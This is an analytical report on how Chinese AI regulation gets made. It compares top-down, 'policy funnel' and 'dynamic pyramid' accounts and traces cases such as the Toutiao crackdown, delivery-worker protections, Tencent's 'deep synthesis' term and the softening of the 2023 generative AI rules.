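# Who Drives Chinese AI Policy: Party Leaders, Ministries or a Wider Circle of Actors

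## China's AI rules and three accounts of who makes them

China has some of the world's earliest and most detailed rules on artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2021, its regulators have issued binding requirements for the algorithms that choose what people see online, for AI-generated images and video, and for chatbots. National plans also set targets for developing AI and spreading it through the economy.

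Observers disagree about who decides the content of China's AI rules. Many outsiders assume a top-down process in which Xi Jinping, who leads both the Chinese Communist Party and the state, settles the important questions with a few colleagues and everyone below carries out their decisions. Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, instead describes a "policy funnel", in which public events, Party ideology, debate among scholars, journalists and companies, and the work of ministries all shape the rules. Chinese regulators may also leave an industry alone for years, crack down on it suddenly and then retreat. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang attributes these swings to how leaders, regulators, firms and the public respond to one another.

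Who makes the rules matters to anyone who wants to predict or influence Chinese AI policy. After Xi met US President Donald Trump in May 2026, the two governments announced official talks on AI, and Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, considered whom the Americans should ask to meet. Sheehan thinks the Chinese officials best placed to talk to Americans often hold little power, while the powerful ones often lack the experience or inclination. If Xi decides policy, forecasters would do best to read his speeches, but if law professors and standards engineers supply much of the text, their articles and drafts may give earlier warning of a new rule.

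Part of the dispute comes from the word "policy", which covers two kinds of decision that different people may make. Leaders may set the direction, for example by deciding that China needs rules for chatbots or that growth should come before control for now. Somebody must then decide what the rules contain, such as whether a chatbot maker has to label its output and how many unacceptable answers a regulator will tolerate.

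### The Party-state and its AI bodies

The Party and the government are formally separate hierarchies, but their bodies and staff overlap so heavily that they can reasonably be called a single Party-state, as they are in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024). The Politburo, a committee of senior leaders, sits at the top of the Party and includes the smaller Standing Committee, which Xi heads. Party commissions set the direction of policy in fields such as cyberspace, finance and science. On the government side, the State Council, led by Premier Li Qiang and roughly equivalent to the US Cabinet, oversees the ministries. The National People's Congress is the legislature and would have to pass any general AI law.

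Sheehan notes that real power lies with the Party, either because a state body reports to a Party commission or because it has a Party committee inside it. Sometimes one organisation is part of both the Party and the state. The internet regulator, for example, is also the office of the Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi used to chair and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now chairs. In 2023 the Party gave the science ministry a similar second role as the office of a revived Central Science and Technology Commission under Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Standing Committee.

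Five bodies matter most for AI:

- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has drafted most of the binding AI rules and enforces them.
- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning body, has coordinated AI policy across the ministries since 2023.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) is responsible for industrial uses of AI and does much of the technical work on rules and standards.
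- The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) led the 2017 AI plan and now advises the leadership on science strategy.
- TC260, a standards committee under the CAC, turns AI rules into technical requirements.

TC260 is the most obscure of these bodies, but its work determines what engineers must do to comply with a rule. A regulation may require companies to keep their training data and their chatbots' answers acceptable. The draft standard of October 2023 set thresholds for both. Objectionable material had to make up less than 4 percent of each training dataset, and a model had to respond acceptably to more than 90 percent of prompts on sensitive subjects.

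The NDRC's role is harder to establish because the leadership never announced it. Sheehan has heard that one of the commission's vice-chairs runs a cross-government working group but could not confirm this. Chinese agencies often issue rules jointly, listing the drafting body first and its co-signatories after it. The visible sign of the NDRC's role is that it has been listed second on key AI rules since mid-2023.

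Almost all of China's AI regulations have come from the ministries, the CAC and the NDRC. The bodies above them give political direction and approval but do not usually work on detailed requirements. The State Council has issued the two big development plans.

### The main documents

| Document | Dates | Issuer | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Generation AI Development Plan | July 2017 | State Council | World leadership in AI by 2030; a timetable for later rules |
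| Recommendation algorithm rules | Draft August 2021; final text December 2021; in force March 2022 | CAC, with MIIT, the police ministry and the market regulator | Controls on what platforms promote; a right to switch recommendations off; protection for workers whose schedules an algorithm sets; a registry of algorithms |
| Deep synthesis rules | Draft January 2022; signature November 2022; in force January 2023 | CAC, with MIIT and the police ministry | Labels on AI-generated or AI-edited content; a ban on fake news |
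| Interim Measures on generative AI services | Draft April 2023; final text July 2023; in force August 2023 | CAC, NDRC and five other bodies | Duties on training data, content and security for services open to the public |
| Content labelling rules | Final text March 2025; in force September 2025 | CAC and other agencies | Visible labels and hidden metadata tags on AI-generated content |
| AI+ plan | August 2025 | State Council | AI in science, industry, consumption and government, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035 |

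Chinese regulators write a rule for one group of applications, see where it falls short and issue another. One set of rules covers "deep synthesis", a Chinese term for using AI to create or alter text, images, sound and video. These rules technically applied to chatbots, but officials had written them with faked videos in mind and signed them five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By April 2023 the CAC had released a new draft, which would have required companies to guarantee the truth and accuracy of their training data. The version that took effect on 15 August was heavily revised, as DigiChina's *Forum* (2023) records, and much looser.

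Each rule also creates tools that later rules can reuse. The main example is the algorithm registry, which Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, describes as an online database where companies report how they train and use algorithms that can sway public opinion, along with an assessment of their own security. The rules on deep synthesis and generative AI reused the registry. During 2023 regulators began to withhold acceptance of a filing until they were satisfied with the model, so a system for gathering information came to work much like a licence.

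The two State Council plans, by contrast, set goals and leave ministries, provinces and companies to work out how to meet them. AI+ was a slogan for some months before it had a plan. In July 2025, *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) still called it a "policy meme", a signal of what the leadership wanted that helped others raise money and support. The formal plan followed in August, and the NDRC leads its implementation.

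In June 2023 the State Council said that it would begin preparing a draft of a general AI law, and Sheehan expected a text as early as that year or the next. As of August 2026, China had added AI provisions to its Cybersecurity Law but had not passed a separate AI statute, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026). Enforcement of the existing rules has tightened, which China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes to the labelling requirements and to new rules for particular sectors.

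### The top-down reading

*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) presents the top-down account. Johnson, of the Jamestown Foundation, argues that the Party leadership has pursued artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level abilities, through an increasingly centralised planning system. In this account, Xi set the direction in his instructions to the Politburo in 2018 and 2025, and ministries, local governments, laboratories and firms follow it as part of a single state-directed project.

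Bartley (2025), in *China's AI Development Trajectory*, also stresses central control but is less absolute. He sees a hybrid in which the Party asserts "vertical control" over technologies it considers strategic, including AI, while local governments and firms still pursue their own interests. Others reject the top-down picture more directly. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, describe a subtler and more collaborative relationship between the state and private companies. According to Xuechen Chen and Lu Xu, whose research is reported in Digital Watch's *Study says China AI governance not purely state-driven*, companies and social groups also help shape safeguards. Chen calls the idea of wholly state-driven oversight a "stereotypical narrative".

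### Sheehan's policy funnel

Sheehan counts the belief that Xi makes every meaningful decision among the most common misconceptions about Chinese AI policy. His alternative has four layers.

The first factor is real-world roots, meaning the economic, political, social and technological conditions that create a need for policy. A new product or a public scandal prompts regulators to act, and wider conditions limit what they can do. For example, ChatGPT prompted the generative AI rules, while China's standing in AI and its growth prospects affected how strict those rules could be.

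The next layer is Xi and Party ideology, which filters events by determining which ones count as problems and what sort of problem each one is. Sheehan uses "ideology" loosely to mean the Party's general way of seeing the world as well as its formal doctrine. For example, the Party expects to choose the nation's headlines, so it sees a news app that gives each reader a different front page as a loss of control, though people elsewhere might see the app as a convenience.

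Think-tank scholars, AI scientists, investigative journalists and corporate lobbyists then argue over what the problem is and what to do about it, in what Sheehan calls the world of ideas. Few of them will argue against the Party's ideology, and they have almost no room to debate a subject such as Taiwan. Debate over AI regulation has been unusually open. Sheehan attributes this to the subject being technical and also new, so that ministries and state-owned firms have not had decades to build up interests they must defend. In his later paper, Sheehan calls this layer the most complex and often the most consequential.

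The Party and state bureaucracies come last, turning proposals into legal text. The CAC coordinated this work for the early rules. It took its chosen issues to the Party's Central Committee and, once it had approval, wrote the drafts with help from outside experts. Other agencies co-signed the rules at the end, which gave them a stake in the result and gave the CAC more help with enforcement.

Sheehan warns against reading the funnel as a one-way path in which ideas enter at the top and come out at the bottom as rules. Proposals "pinball" back and forth between the layers, and the order and weight of the layers change from case to case. This makes the model more believable but less of a theory, because an observer can use it to decide where to look for influence but not to predict which influence will win.

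Sheehan arrived at the model through a method he calls reverse engineering. He breaks the finished text of a regulation into its terms, concepts and requirements, then looks for the origin of each. If a regulation contains an unusual phrase, he searches state media for its first appearances and asks who was using it and what they were worried about. He fills some of the gaps by talking to people who advised on the drafting, though most drafting happens behind closed doors.

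Working backward from the final regulation is a good way to find where a clause came from, but it is weaker at detecting proposals that officials dropped because they knew the leadership would not accept them, since these do not appear in the text. The method will therefore tend to pick up contributions from below more easily than vetoes from above.

Sheehan accepts that such vetoes exist. He describes Xi as setting the "direction of travel", because officials work on the problems Xi considers important, and as the "ultimate backstop", because they will not adopt anything that plainly contradicts his stated wishes. But Sheehan argued in 2024 that Xi had not written the rules, that they did not come from "top-down edicts", and that the people who did most to shape them included mid-level officials, academics, technologists, journalists and policy researchers at technology companies.

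The 2024 paper bases that finding on rules that the CAC drafted for public-facing algorithms and generative AI, and it examines two of them closely, those on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis. It does not cover industrial promotion, chips or military policy, so the finding may not apply there. Johnson's evidence consists largely of Politburo sessions, State Council plans and local programmes to promote AGI. Because the two writers mostly read different documents, each could be right about the ones he read.

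### Zhang's dynamic pyramid

Zhang's account deals with change over time. In *High Wire* (2024), a book on China's regulation of its technology giants, Zhang proposed a "dynamic pyramid" model with three features: hierarchy, volatility and fragility. Zhang explains them in an interview with Hendrix (2024), *How China Regulates Tech*. Regulators look to the top leadership, so they do too little while it favours an industry and too much once its attitude changes. This hierarchy makes policy volatile. It also makes the results fragile, because bad news reaches leaders slowly and they reverse course only after the damage has grown large.

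Zhang based the model mainly on the crackdown on companies such as Alibaba that began in late 2020, but it also applies to AI. When Zhang discussed the book in The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, regulators were at the lenient point in the cycle with Chinese AI developers, to give them an advantage over American and European rivals.

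## How journalists, scholars and companies shape the rules

Sheehan supports the policy funnel with case histories that run from a public event to a clause in a regulation. People outside the government contributed much more in some cases than in others, and the evidence for their influence also varies.

### Toutiao and the missing editor-in-chief

Toutiao ("Headlines") is a news app whose algorithm gives each user a different stream of stories. ByteDance, which later created TikTok, launched it in 2012, and by 2016 it was the most popular news app in China. In December 2016 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the business magazine *Caijing* that the app simply matched people with whatever interested them, vulgar or not. He said Toutiao was not a media company and did not need an editor-in-chief.

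Sheehan traces the reaction in the state press. On 23 December the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, insisted in an editorial that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more, though it did not name Toutiao. From 18 to 20 September 2017 its website published an article attacking recommendation algorithms each day. The writers complained that software had replaced editors, let vulgar material spread, trapped readers in an "information cocoon" and harmed people who made original work. The last article ended with a call for the government to improve its regulations.

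Regulators punished ByteDance well before they wrote rules for the industry. In December 2017 the Beijing office of the CAC summoned the managers of Toutiao, who two days later replaced the app's social news feed with one promoting the Party's account of events. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and the broadcasting regulator permanently banned another ByteDance app, which people used to share jokes. Zhang Yiming apologised in public. The CAC then made the same demands general requirements, first in a content regulation of December 2019 and then in the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms. Platforms must "actively transmit positive energy", and their staff must be able to intervene in lists of trending topics to keep them in line with "mainstream value orientations".

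This case fits the top-down reading well. The Party's own newspaper defined the problem, and its first editorial demanded something close to the duty that followed, which was to have people rather than software answer for what the public sees. Users had real complaints about the app, including deceptive medical advertisements, but Sheehan thinks the main reason for the regulation was the Party's loss of control over the headlines. He does not trace the campaign to an order from Xi, although Xi had told official media earlier in 2016 that they must serve the Party.

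### Delivery workers and Article 20

Article 20 of the same rules requires companies that use algorithms to assign work to protect workers' rights to pay and rest, and to improve the algorithms that set their orders, wages and hours. This has little to do with online content, and protecting workers was not an obvious concern of the CAC or the agencies that signed the rules with it.

In 2020 about 6 million people delivered meals in China. Two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, held 98 percent of the market, and their algorithms set the riders' routes, deadlines and pay. Sun Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, Zheng Guanghai of Central China Normal University and other sociologists had spent years surveying the riders. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* drew heavily on their research for a long investigation, "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System". It reported that riders ran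 red lights and rode against traffic to meet their deadlines, and that some of them died.

The article spread quickly and caused a public outcry. Ele.me responded by letting customers wait five more minutes, and Meituan added eight minutes of flexible delivery time, but many commentators dismissed both changes as cosmetic. State media joined the criticism, and a leading television presenter called for more government oversight. On 7 July 2021 the State Council told delivery platforms to improve the algorithms that assign orders and determine pay. Later that month seven agencies instructed them to set deadlines with a "moderate algorithm" instead of "the strictest algorithm". The CAC included the worker protections in its draft algorithm rules in August.

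This case offers the most direct evidence of outside influence, because advisers who took part in the drafting told Sheehan that the *Renwu* article and the outcry had sparked the clause. But the leadership already had reason to want what the journalists and sociologists were asking for. The State Council had taken up the issue before the CAC published its draft, and Xi was promoting "common prosperity", a campaign to narrow the wealth gap.

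The riders had much less freedom to press their case. Police often detained the leaders of delivery strikes, and in early 2021 they arrested a prominent labour organiser shortly after an Ele.me driver set himself on fire over unpaid wages. In Sheehan's view, the authorities' standard response to social problems is to arrest people who organise without permission and also address the cause of the public's anger. The riders' complaint could therefore influence the rules through academic research and a magazine owned by a state publisher, but the authorities would not accept it from a workers' movement.

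The clause had some effect on the companies. An engineering manager at one of the platforms said in 2022 that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top priority, and Meituan stated in its public registry filing that it calculates four delivery times and chooses the longest. Anecdotal evidence suggests delivery work is still gruelling.

### Tencent and "deep synthesis"

In February 2019 an internet user replaced one actress's face with another's in a clip from a television drama, and the video went viral. That August the face-swapping app Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days. Officials and journalists called the technology by a Chinese translation of "deepfake", and in November the CAC issued a first, hurried rule on it.

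Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat and large film, streaming and games businesses, had plans for AI-generated content and reason to fear a broad crackdown. In a May 2020 report, its in-house think tank rejected "deepfake" as an "amateur and unscientific" name for the whole field and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. The researchers acknowledged the risks of fraud, misinformation and election interference but advised governments not to rush to regulate.

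According to Sheehan, the term "deep synthesis" had never appeared in Chinese state media before the report. The Party's Central Committee still wrote "deepfakes" when it listed the subject for regulation in December 2020. The draft rules that the CAC published in January 2022 had "deep synthesis" in the title and did not use the word "deepfake".

The sequence strongly suggests that Tencent supplied the name, but it does not show how the name reached the drafters, which Sheehan calls a mystery. Tencent's lobbyists may have pressed for the term, or officials may have picked it up after other policy writers adopted it. Chen and Xu, in *State, Society, and Market*, report that Chinese technology companies see the new label as a major achievement, but they cite Sheehan for this, so it is not independent confirmation.

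Tencent's report may also have hurt the company. To show how useful the technology could be, its researchers described many products besides face swaps, and the CAC adopted a similarly broad definition. The regulators may have planned a broad rule anyway. If they did take the idea from the report, Tencent got milder language but also brought more of its own industry under regulation.

### How experts enter the drafting

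The CAC has long experience controlling online content but fewer specialists in AI law and engineering, so its officials rely on outsiders. They talk informally with some scholars, invite others to workshops and commission reports. They may ask a few scholars to draft parts of a regulation, sometimes as members of a formal "expert drafting small group". They may consult more than a hundred people on a single regulation.

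That number shows that consultation is routine, but not that any one adviser has much power. Officials choose whom to invite and which advice to use. According to Sheehan, their choices depend partly on which CAC bureau leads the drafting, because a bureau chief may have an established network of experts or prefer lawyers to engineers.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the MIIT, has one of the best-documented roles. In early 2019 the CAC asked an industry alliance that CAICT effectively leads to set up a committee on AI and online content. CAICT ran the committee with Zhejiang University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In its first year the committee held workshops with the large platforms and drafted a pledge for companies to protect users' data and respect their choices. It also wrote technical requirements for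 recommendation algorithms, which by 2020 had become the basis of an official certificate for news services. For its work on deepfakes, it asked companies to submit descriptions of their software and any recommendations they had. The CAC could learn about recommendation algorithms and deepfakes this way, and try out requirements before it wrote binding rules.

The influence of individual scholars is harder to establish. In his 2023 paper, Sheehan listed four as particularly notable: Sun Ping, Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, and Xue Lan and Liang Zheng of Tsinghua University. Sun's research had a traceable influence on Article 20. Sheehan also credits Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance with sophisticated reports that drew lessons from foreign rules on algorithms and made recommendations for China. But he does not connect Zhang, Xue or Liang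 to a specific provision, so the evidence for their influence is their prominence in the debate.

A rule that resembles an earlier proposal may not have come from it, and China's algorithm registry is an example. The legal scholar Liu Deliang called for such a registry in 2016, after a student died following a bogus medical treatment advertised on the search engine Baidu. Years later, while the CAC was consulting on its algorithm rules, another expert pointed to New York City's public directory of the algorithms its agencies use. Either suggestion could have inspired the Chinese registry, but officials might also have reached the idea on their own. They had long registered everything from books to construction projects, and the CAC had set up a registry for blockchain services in 2019.

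### Do companies and society make the rules too?

Sheehan's cases are mostly about who influences a regulation before the government issues it. Chen and Xu argue more broadly that the state, companies and society "co-produce" the rules, including technical standards and the companies' own policies. They collected all these kinds of documents on protecting minors and controlling content, then compared who had issued them and which social norms they expressed.

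China began building systems to limit children's online gaming in 2005 and later extended the approach to short videos and generative AI. The Interim Measures require providers to prevent minors from becoming over-reliant on or addicted to their services. Chen and Xu attribute these policies mainly to worried parents, since children's use of chatbots has little bearing on the regime's survival. Companies such as Tencent and the video platform Kuaishou also helped write the details, as did universities such as Peking and Tsinghua. Companies and universities made up most of the committee that drafted a 2022 guideline on AI applications for children. In 2021 ByteDance limited verified users under 14 to 40 minutes a day on Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, and locked them out between 10 pm and 6 am.

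Chen and Xu argue that foreign scholars study China's bans on "illegal" material, such as calls for secession, but neglect a second category of "undesirable" material, such as gore, clickbait and vulgarity, which many people dislike for reasons unrelated to politics. They see a similar consensus against falsehood. In February 2024 a popular video blogger claimed to have found a Chinese pupil's lost homework in a Paris restaurant. Journalists and internet users checked schools across the country and found no such child. The police penalised the blogger for spreading rumours, but the big platforms imposed the heavier punishment by permanently closing accounts that earned an estimated 20 million yuan (about $2.7 million) or more a year. Chen and Xu argue that the platforms acted out of commercial interest, because advertisers do not want to appear beside someone the public considers dishonest.

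These cases show that companies write and enforce many rules of their own, but not that they do so independently of the state. ByteDance introduced its time limit in the same year that the press regulator tightened its restrictions on gaming, and the police had their own case against the blogger. The companies may have been responding to public opinion, anticipating what officials wanted, or both. Chen and Xu also define AI governance broadly enough to include much ordinary internet regulation, and they accept that more politically sensitive fields need separate study. Their conclusion is therefore best supported where the Party and the public want similar things.

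### The unfinished AI law

A national AI law would give experts a chance to shape the whole system instead of single clauses, and it would have greater legal force than the existing rules. 钟 (2026), in *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* in the prosecutors' newspaper *Procuratorate Daily*, quotes a lawyer, Zeng Lin, on the limits of the Interim Measures. Because the Measures are only departmental rules, courts may use them to judge how much care a company should have taken, but not as the direct legal basis for deciding whether it infringed a copyright.

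After the State Council's June 2023 announcement, Chinese scholars expected the AI law to combine and extend the existing rules. Nearly three years later, the law was still an item in official plans. On 11 May 2026, the State Council promised to speed up "comprehensive" legislation for the healthy development of AI. Under the legislature's plan, published the same day, research and drafting would proceed, with formal review "as circumstances allow".

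Some prominent scholars advised patience, so the delay does not simply mean that leaders ignored the experts. In *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026), an interview in *Legal Daily* (法治日报), Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences recommended continuing with field-specific rules and passing a unified law when conditions were ripe. Zhi argued that AI is used too differently across industries for one early law to contain much beyond general principles. Dai Xin of Peking University wanted a law that would establish which bodies decide which questions and by what procedures. The *Procuratorate Daily* article also describes an early consensus among scholars against passing one all-embracing law in a single step.

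On 24 September 2026 scholars at Zhejiang University released a complete proposed AI law of 99 articles. They had cut it from 174 in five rounds of revision over almost half a year, according to the Red Star News (红星新闻) report *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布 对话孙笑侠* (2026). The team visited more than 20 companies and exchanged views with ministries. According to Sun Xiaoxia of the university, the draft's central principle is that risk comes from a mismatch between a system's capability, the reliability of its judgement and the task people give it. A system that reads medical scans quickly may still be unfit to diagnose difficult cases alone. The draft therefore grades systems by capability and reliability, and tasks by possible impact. Tasks that affect matters such as health, personal liberty or employment would count as high-impact by default.

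Scholars interviewed for Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) said that Zhejiang University's draft AI law responds to company complaints about duplicated compliance work, too many procedures before a product can launch and heavy burdens on smaller firms. The draft is only a proposal, and its writers intend to keep revising it.

Scholars can offer the government arguments and even a finished draft law, but they cannot make it act. In March 2026 the justice minister, He Rong, said that work on AI legislation would speed up during the year. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, promised faster work on a "foundational, comprehensive" AI law and also promised safety standards and ethical guidelines covering the whole life cycle of AI systems. This latest promise came from the NDRC rather than the CAC. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*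 (2026) noted the next day that China still had no dedicated national AI law.

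## How ministries bargain, and why the 2023 generative AI rules were softened

An agency that drafts an AI regulation usually has to win over other agencies before it can issue the final text. Sheehan reconstructed the route that the CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis appear to have taken:

1. One of the CAC's bureaus, of which there are more than a dozen, writes a draft with outside help.
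2. The other CAC bureaus comment on it.
3. Other ministries and agencies comment.
4. The CAC publishes the draft so that companies, experts and the public can respond.
5. The CAC revises the draft and sends it round the ministries again.
6. The CAC issues the final text, sometimes jointly with agencies that oversee part of the subject.

Other ministries therefore have two chances to object, before the public sees the draft and again after the comments come in. The final text does not name the bureau that wrote it, so Sheehan infers the bureau from the office that receives the comments. On that evidence, the Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law wrote the first two AI rules and the Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau wrote the generative AI draft.

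Outsiders can compare the published draft with the final text, but they cannot see the comments or the exchanges between ministries. Since 2018 the State Council has required public consultation on almost all major regulations. *Public Consultation and Policy Change in China's Cyber Governance* (Brussee 2026) reports that the CAC accepts comments by email and letter, and, for formal legislation, through a Ministry of Justice website. The CAC usually holds one round of consultation and never publishes the comments.

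### How the CAC won its mandate and its co-signatories

Several agencies could have claimed authority to regulate algorithms. The CAC and the broadcasting regulator each punished ByteDance in 2018, and the CAC has also had disputes with the police ministry over authority for online content and data. The CAC strengthened its claim with its 2019 regulations on deepfakes and online content.

In December 2020 the Party's Central Committee issued an outline to guide legislation and regulation until 2025. Its long list of tasks included regulating recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Sheehan credits their inclusion to the CAC's "policy entrepreneurship", because the agency had made itself the main regulator of both and then got them onto the leadership's agenda. If he is right, the CAC sought the order from the leadership that it later carried out. He infers this from the sequence of events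 and does not say who proposed the two items.

Even with the Central Committee's backing, the CAC still had to bargain with other agencies. It issued the August 2021 draft of the algorithm rules alone, but the market regulator and other agencies co-signed the final version, which added a clause against using algorithms for monopolistic practices or unfair competition. The market regulator is China's main antitrust authority and was then pursuing the large internet platforms. Sheehan thinks the CAC most likely added the clause at the regulator's request, as part of the bargaining it does to win co-signatories.

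The explanation is plausible, but the market regulator did not sign the later generative AI rules, which contain a similar clause. The April 2023 draft prohibited unfair competition, and the final text added monopoly to the prohibition. The CAC may have copied the language from its own earlier rules, or the market regulator may have commented without signing. A list of co-signatories therefore does not necessarily show everyone who influenced a text.

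Other agencies can also lose to the CAC. Earlier research that Brussee cites found that they barely influenced the Cybersecurity Law because the CAC was strong enough to override their objections. Scholars also thought little could change once a draft was public. Ten experts discussed the generative AI draft in DigiChina's April 2023 forum, and none explicitly raised the possibility of a major overhaul.

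### From the April draft to the Interim Measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published its draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023, 132 days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The CAC's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) differs from that draft, which DigiChina translated as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), on most of the points that companies would have found costly.

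| Subject | April draft | July Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI products to serve the public, with no stated exemption | Services to the public, with an exemption for research and internal use |
| Accuracy of output | Output must be "true and accurate" | Providers must take "effective measures" to improve accuracy and reliability |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that data is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take "effective measures" to improve these qualities |
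| Unacceptable output | Filtering, and retraining within three months to prevent a repeat | Prompt removal, retraining with no deadline and a report to the authorities |
| Security assessment and registry filing | Every service open to the public | Services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people |
| Users' data | Real identities required; no profiling from what users type | A service agreement with registered users; no express ban on profiling |
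| Over-reliance and addiction | Protection for all users | Protection for minors |
| Penalties where no other law applies | Fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (up to about $14,000), and suspension or termination of the service | Warnings, orders to correct the problem and suspension; no fines |
| Issuer | CAC | CAC, NDRC, MOST, MIIT, the education and police ministries and the broadcasting regulator |

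*China's censors back down on generative AI*, an article from MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China, treats the exemption as the most important change. The exemption let companies develop models, and use them for work such as industrial automation, without following the regulation until they offered a service to the public. Sun and Zeng note in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* that the draft left doubt about whether a model licensed to one company for its own staff counted as a public service. The new wording removed much of that doubt.

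Under the draft, a company would have broken the accuracy rule if its chatbot made a false statement, however careful the company had been. The CAC changed this to a requirement that companies make an effort to be accurate. Brussee cites an example from Jeremy Daum, who analyses Chinese legislation at China Law Translate. A picture of a dragon is accurate as an illustration of folklore but not of zoology, so a company cannot know in advance whether its product will be used to mislead.

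The CAC softened companies' liability less than these changes might suggest, because providers are still responsible as producers of online content. According to Sun and Zeng, the draft used a new, undefined term for this role, while the final text uses one from the CAC's 2019 content regulation. That legal category is more familiar to companies, but it fits chatbots awkwardly because the software produces content in response to users' prompts.

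Some provisions became stricter. Companies must report illegal content, and the CAC can have foreign services blocked if they break the rules. Sun and Zeng think that inspectors can now demand the training data and algorithms, where the draft asked only for descriptions. The bans on subversion, separatism and other political content stayed. The CAC therefore gave up much of its control over research and business uses but kept its control over what chatbots tell the public. It also added "interim" to the title, signalling that the rules might change again.

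### Why the CAC gave way

Sheehan promised a third paper on the debates behind this regulation, but he does not appear to have published it. Explanations of the change therefore rest on the two texts, the dates and the work of other researchers.

Companies and experts had clear objections. Chinese scholars published critical articles and sent them to the CAC, and AI specialists called for major revisions to the guarantee on training data, which would have covered billions of items. Sun and Zeng think several changes came from such feedback, and they name Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime, YITU, Megvii and CloudWalk, along with research institutes affiliated with bodies such as the MIIT. The revisions closely match the complaints, but the CAC keeps the comments secret, so outsiders cannot link a particular submission to a particular clause. An institute under the MIIT may also be speaking for its ministry,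 which makes it hard to separate outside advice from rivalry between ministries.

The other ministries' interests are easiest to see in the new articles, which give development and security equal weight, encourage the use of AI across industries, and promote shared computing power and access to public data. The NDRC already ran national projects to build computing infrastructure, and the MIIT is responsible for industrial applications. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* reported that more ministries had joined the drafting, with the NDRC and MOST prominent among them. But if the CAC followed its usual procedure, these ministries had seen the draft before April. Either the CAC rushed that consultation, or the ministries did not yet have enough influence to change the text.

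Their influence may have grown because the leadership feared falling behind the United States. In his 2026 article on whom Americans should talk to, Sheehan writes that ChatGPT exposed an alarming gap, which led the top leaders to reconsider how tightly to control technology companies. They apparently gave the NDRC its coordinating role as part of that change. US export controls had also restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips since October 2022. MERICS argues that the CAC had rarely regulated a technology so important to competition between the two countries.

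On 28 April 2023, while the public could still comment on the draft, Xi chaired a Politburo meeting that called for attention to general AI, an environment for innovation and the prevention of risks. Officials quoted the meeting's statement in a question-and-answer document on the Interim Measures and listed carrying out Xi's instructions as their first reason for issuing the rules. Chinese officials routinely credit the leadership in this way, so the document does not prove that Xi intervened. The meeting had also called for caution, not only growth.

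The CAC acted quickly after that meeting. Comments closed on 10 May, and the CAC's leaders approved the regulation 13 days later, on 23 May. The order carrying all seven agencies' names is dated 10 July. If the version approved in May was close to the published one, the CAC accepted the main changes within two weeks. The order does not show whether the other ministries won further changes before July.

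The leadership's concern best explains why an agency preoccupied with security softened the rules so fast. It does not explain the detailed changes, because the Politburo's statement does not address a three-month deadline for retraining or the accuracy of training data. Those changes more likely came from people who knew how companies build models, including experts at the companies and at the ministries' own institutes. The ministries had reason to support the changes and had more power to insist on them once the leadership's priorities shifted.

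### How much the CAC usually changes its drafts

Brussee tested whether the generative AI case was typical by comparing 25 CAC drafts with their final versions. The documents date from 2014 to 2023 and cover subjects from censorship to children's privacy.

One of his measures, Jaccard similarity, is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the total number of distinct words in the two texts combined. If a draft says "providers must verify data" and the final version says "providers must improve data quality", they share three of six distinct words, so their similarity is 0.5. Identical vocabularies score 1, and a lower score means more rewriting. Brussee also used cosine similarity, which compares how often each word appears and is less sensitive to differences in length.

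He then sorted the documents by how much the CAC was likely to care about the outcome. He assumed it cared strongly about censorship, critical infrastructure and its own procedures, moderately about AI and data exports, and weakly about consumer protection. The median Jaccard similarity was 0.78 where preferences were strong and 0.53 where they were weak, so the CAC rewrote more when it cared less. The opposite claim appears in one of the article's subheadings, but the figures and discussion support this reading.

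Drafts also changed more when more agencies issued the final document. The correlation between the number of issuers and the similarity of draft and final text was −0.25 on the Jaccard measure and −0.38 on the cosine measure, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The relationship is much stronger without one exception, a 2022 regulation on cybersecurity reviews that had 13 co-issuers but hardly changed. With only 25 pairs, however, neither of the original correlations is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The result is suggestive evidence of bargaining between ministries, and it is consistent with the cases of the monopoly clause and the Interim Measures.

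Public controversy made no clear difference overall to how much the CAC changed its draft rules, though Brussee had to judge for himself which subjects were controversial because he could not see the comments. The CAC did make larger changes to rules on personal data, where the public's complaints are mostly about companies, than to rules on censorship, where they are about the state. New technologies did not lead to more rewriting.

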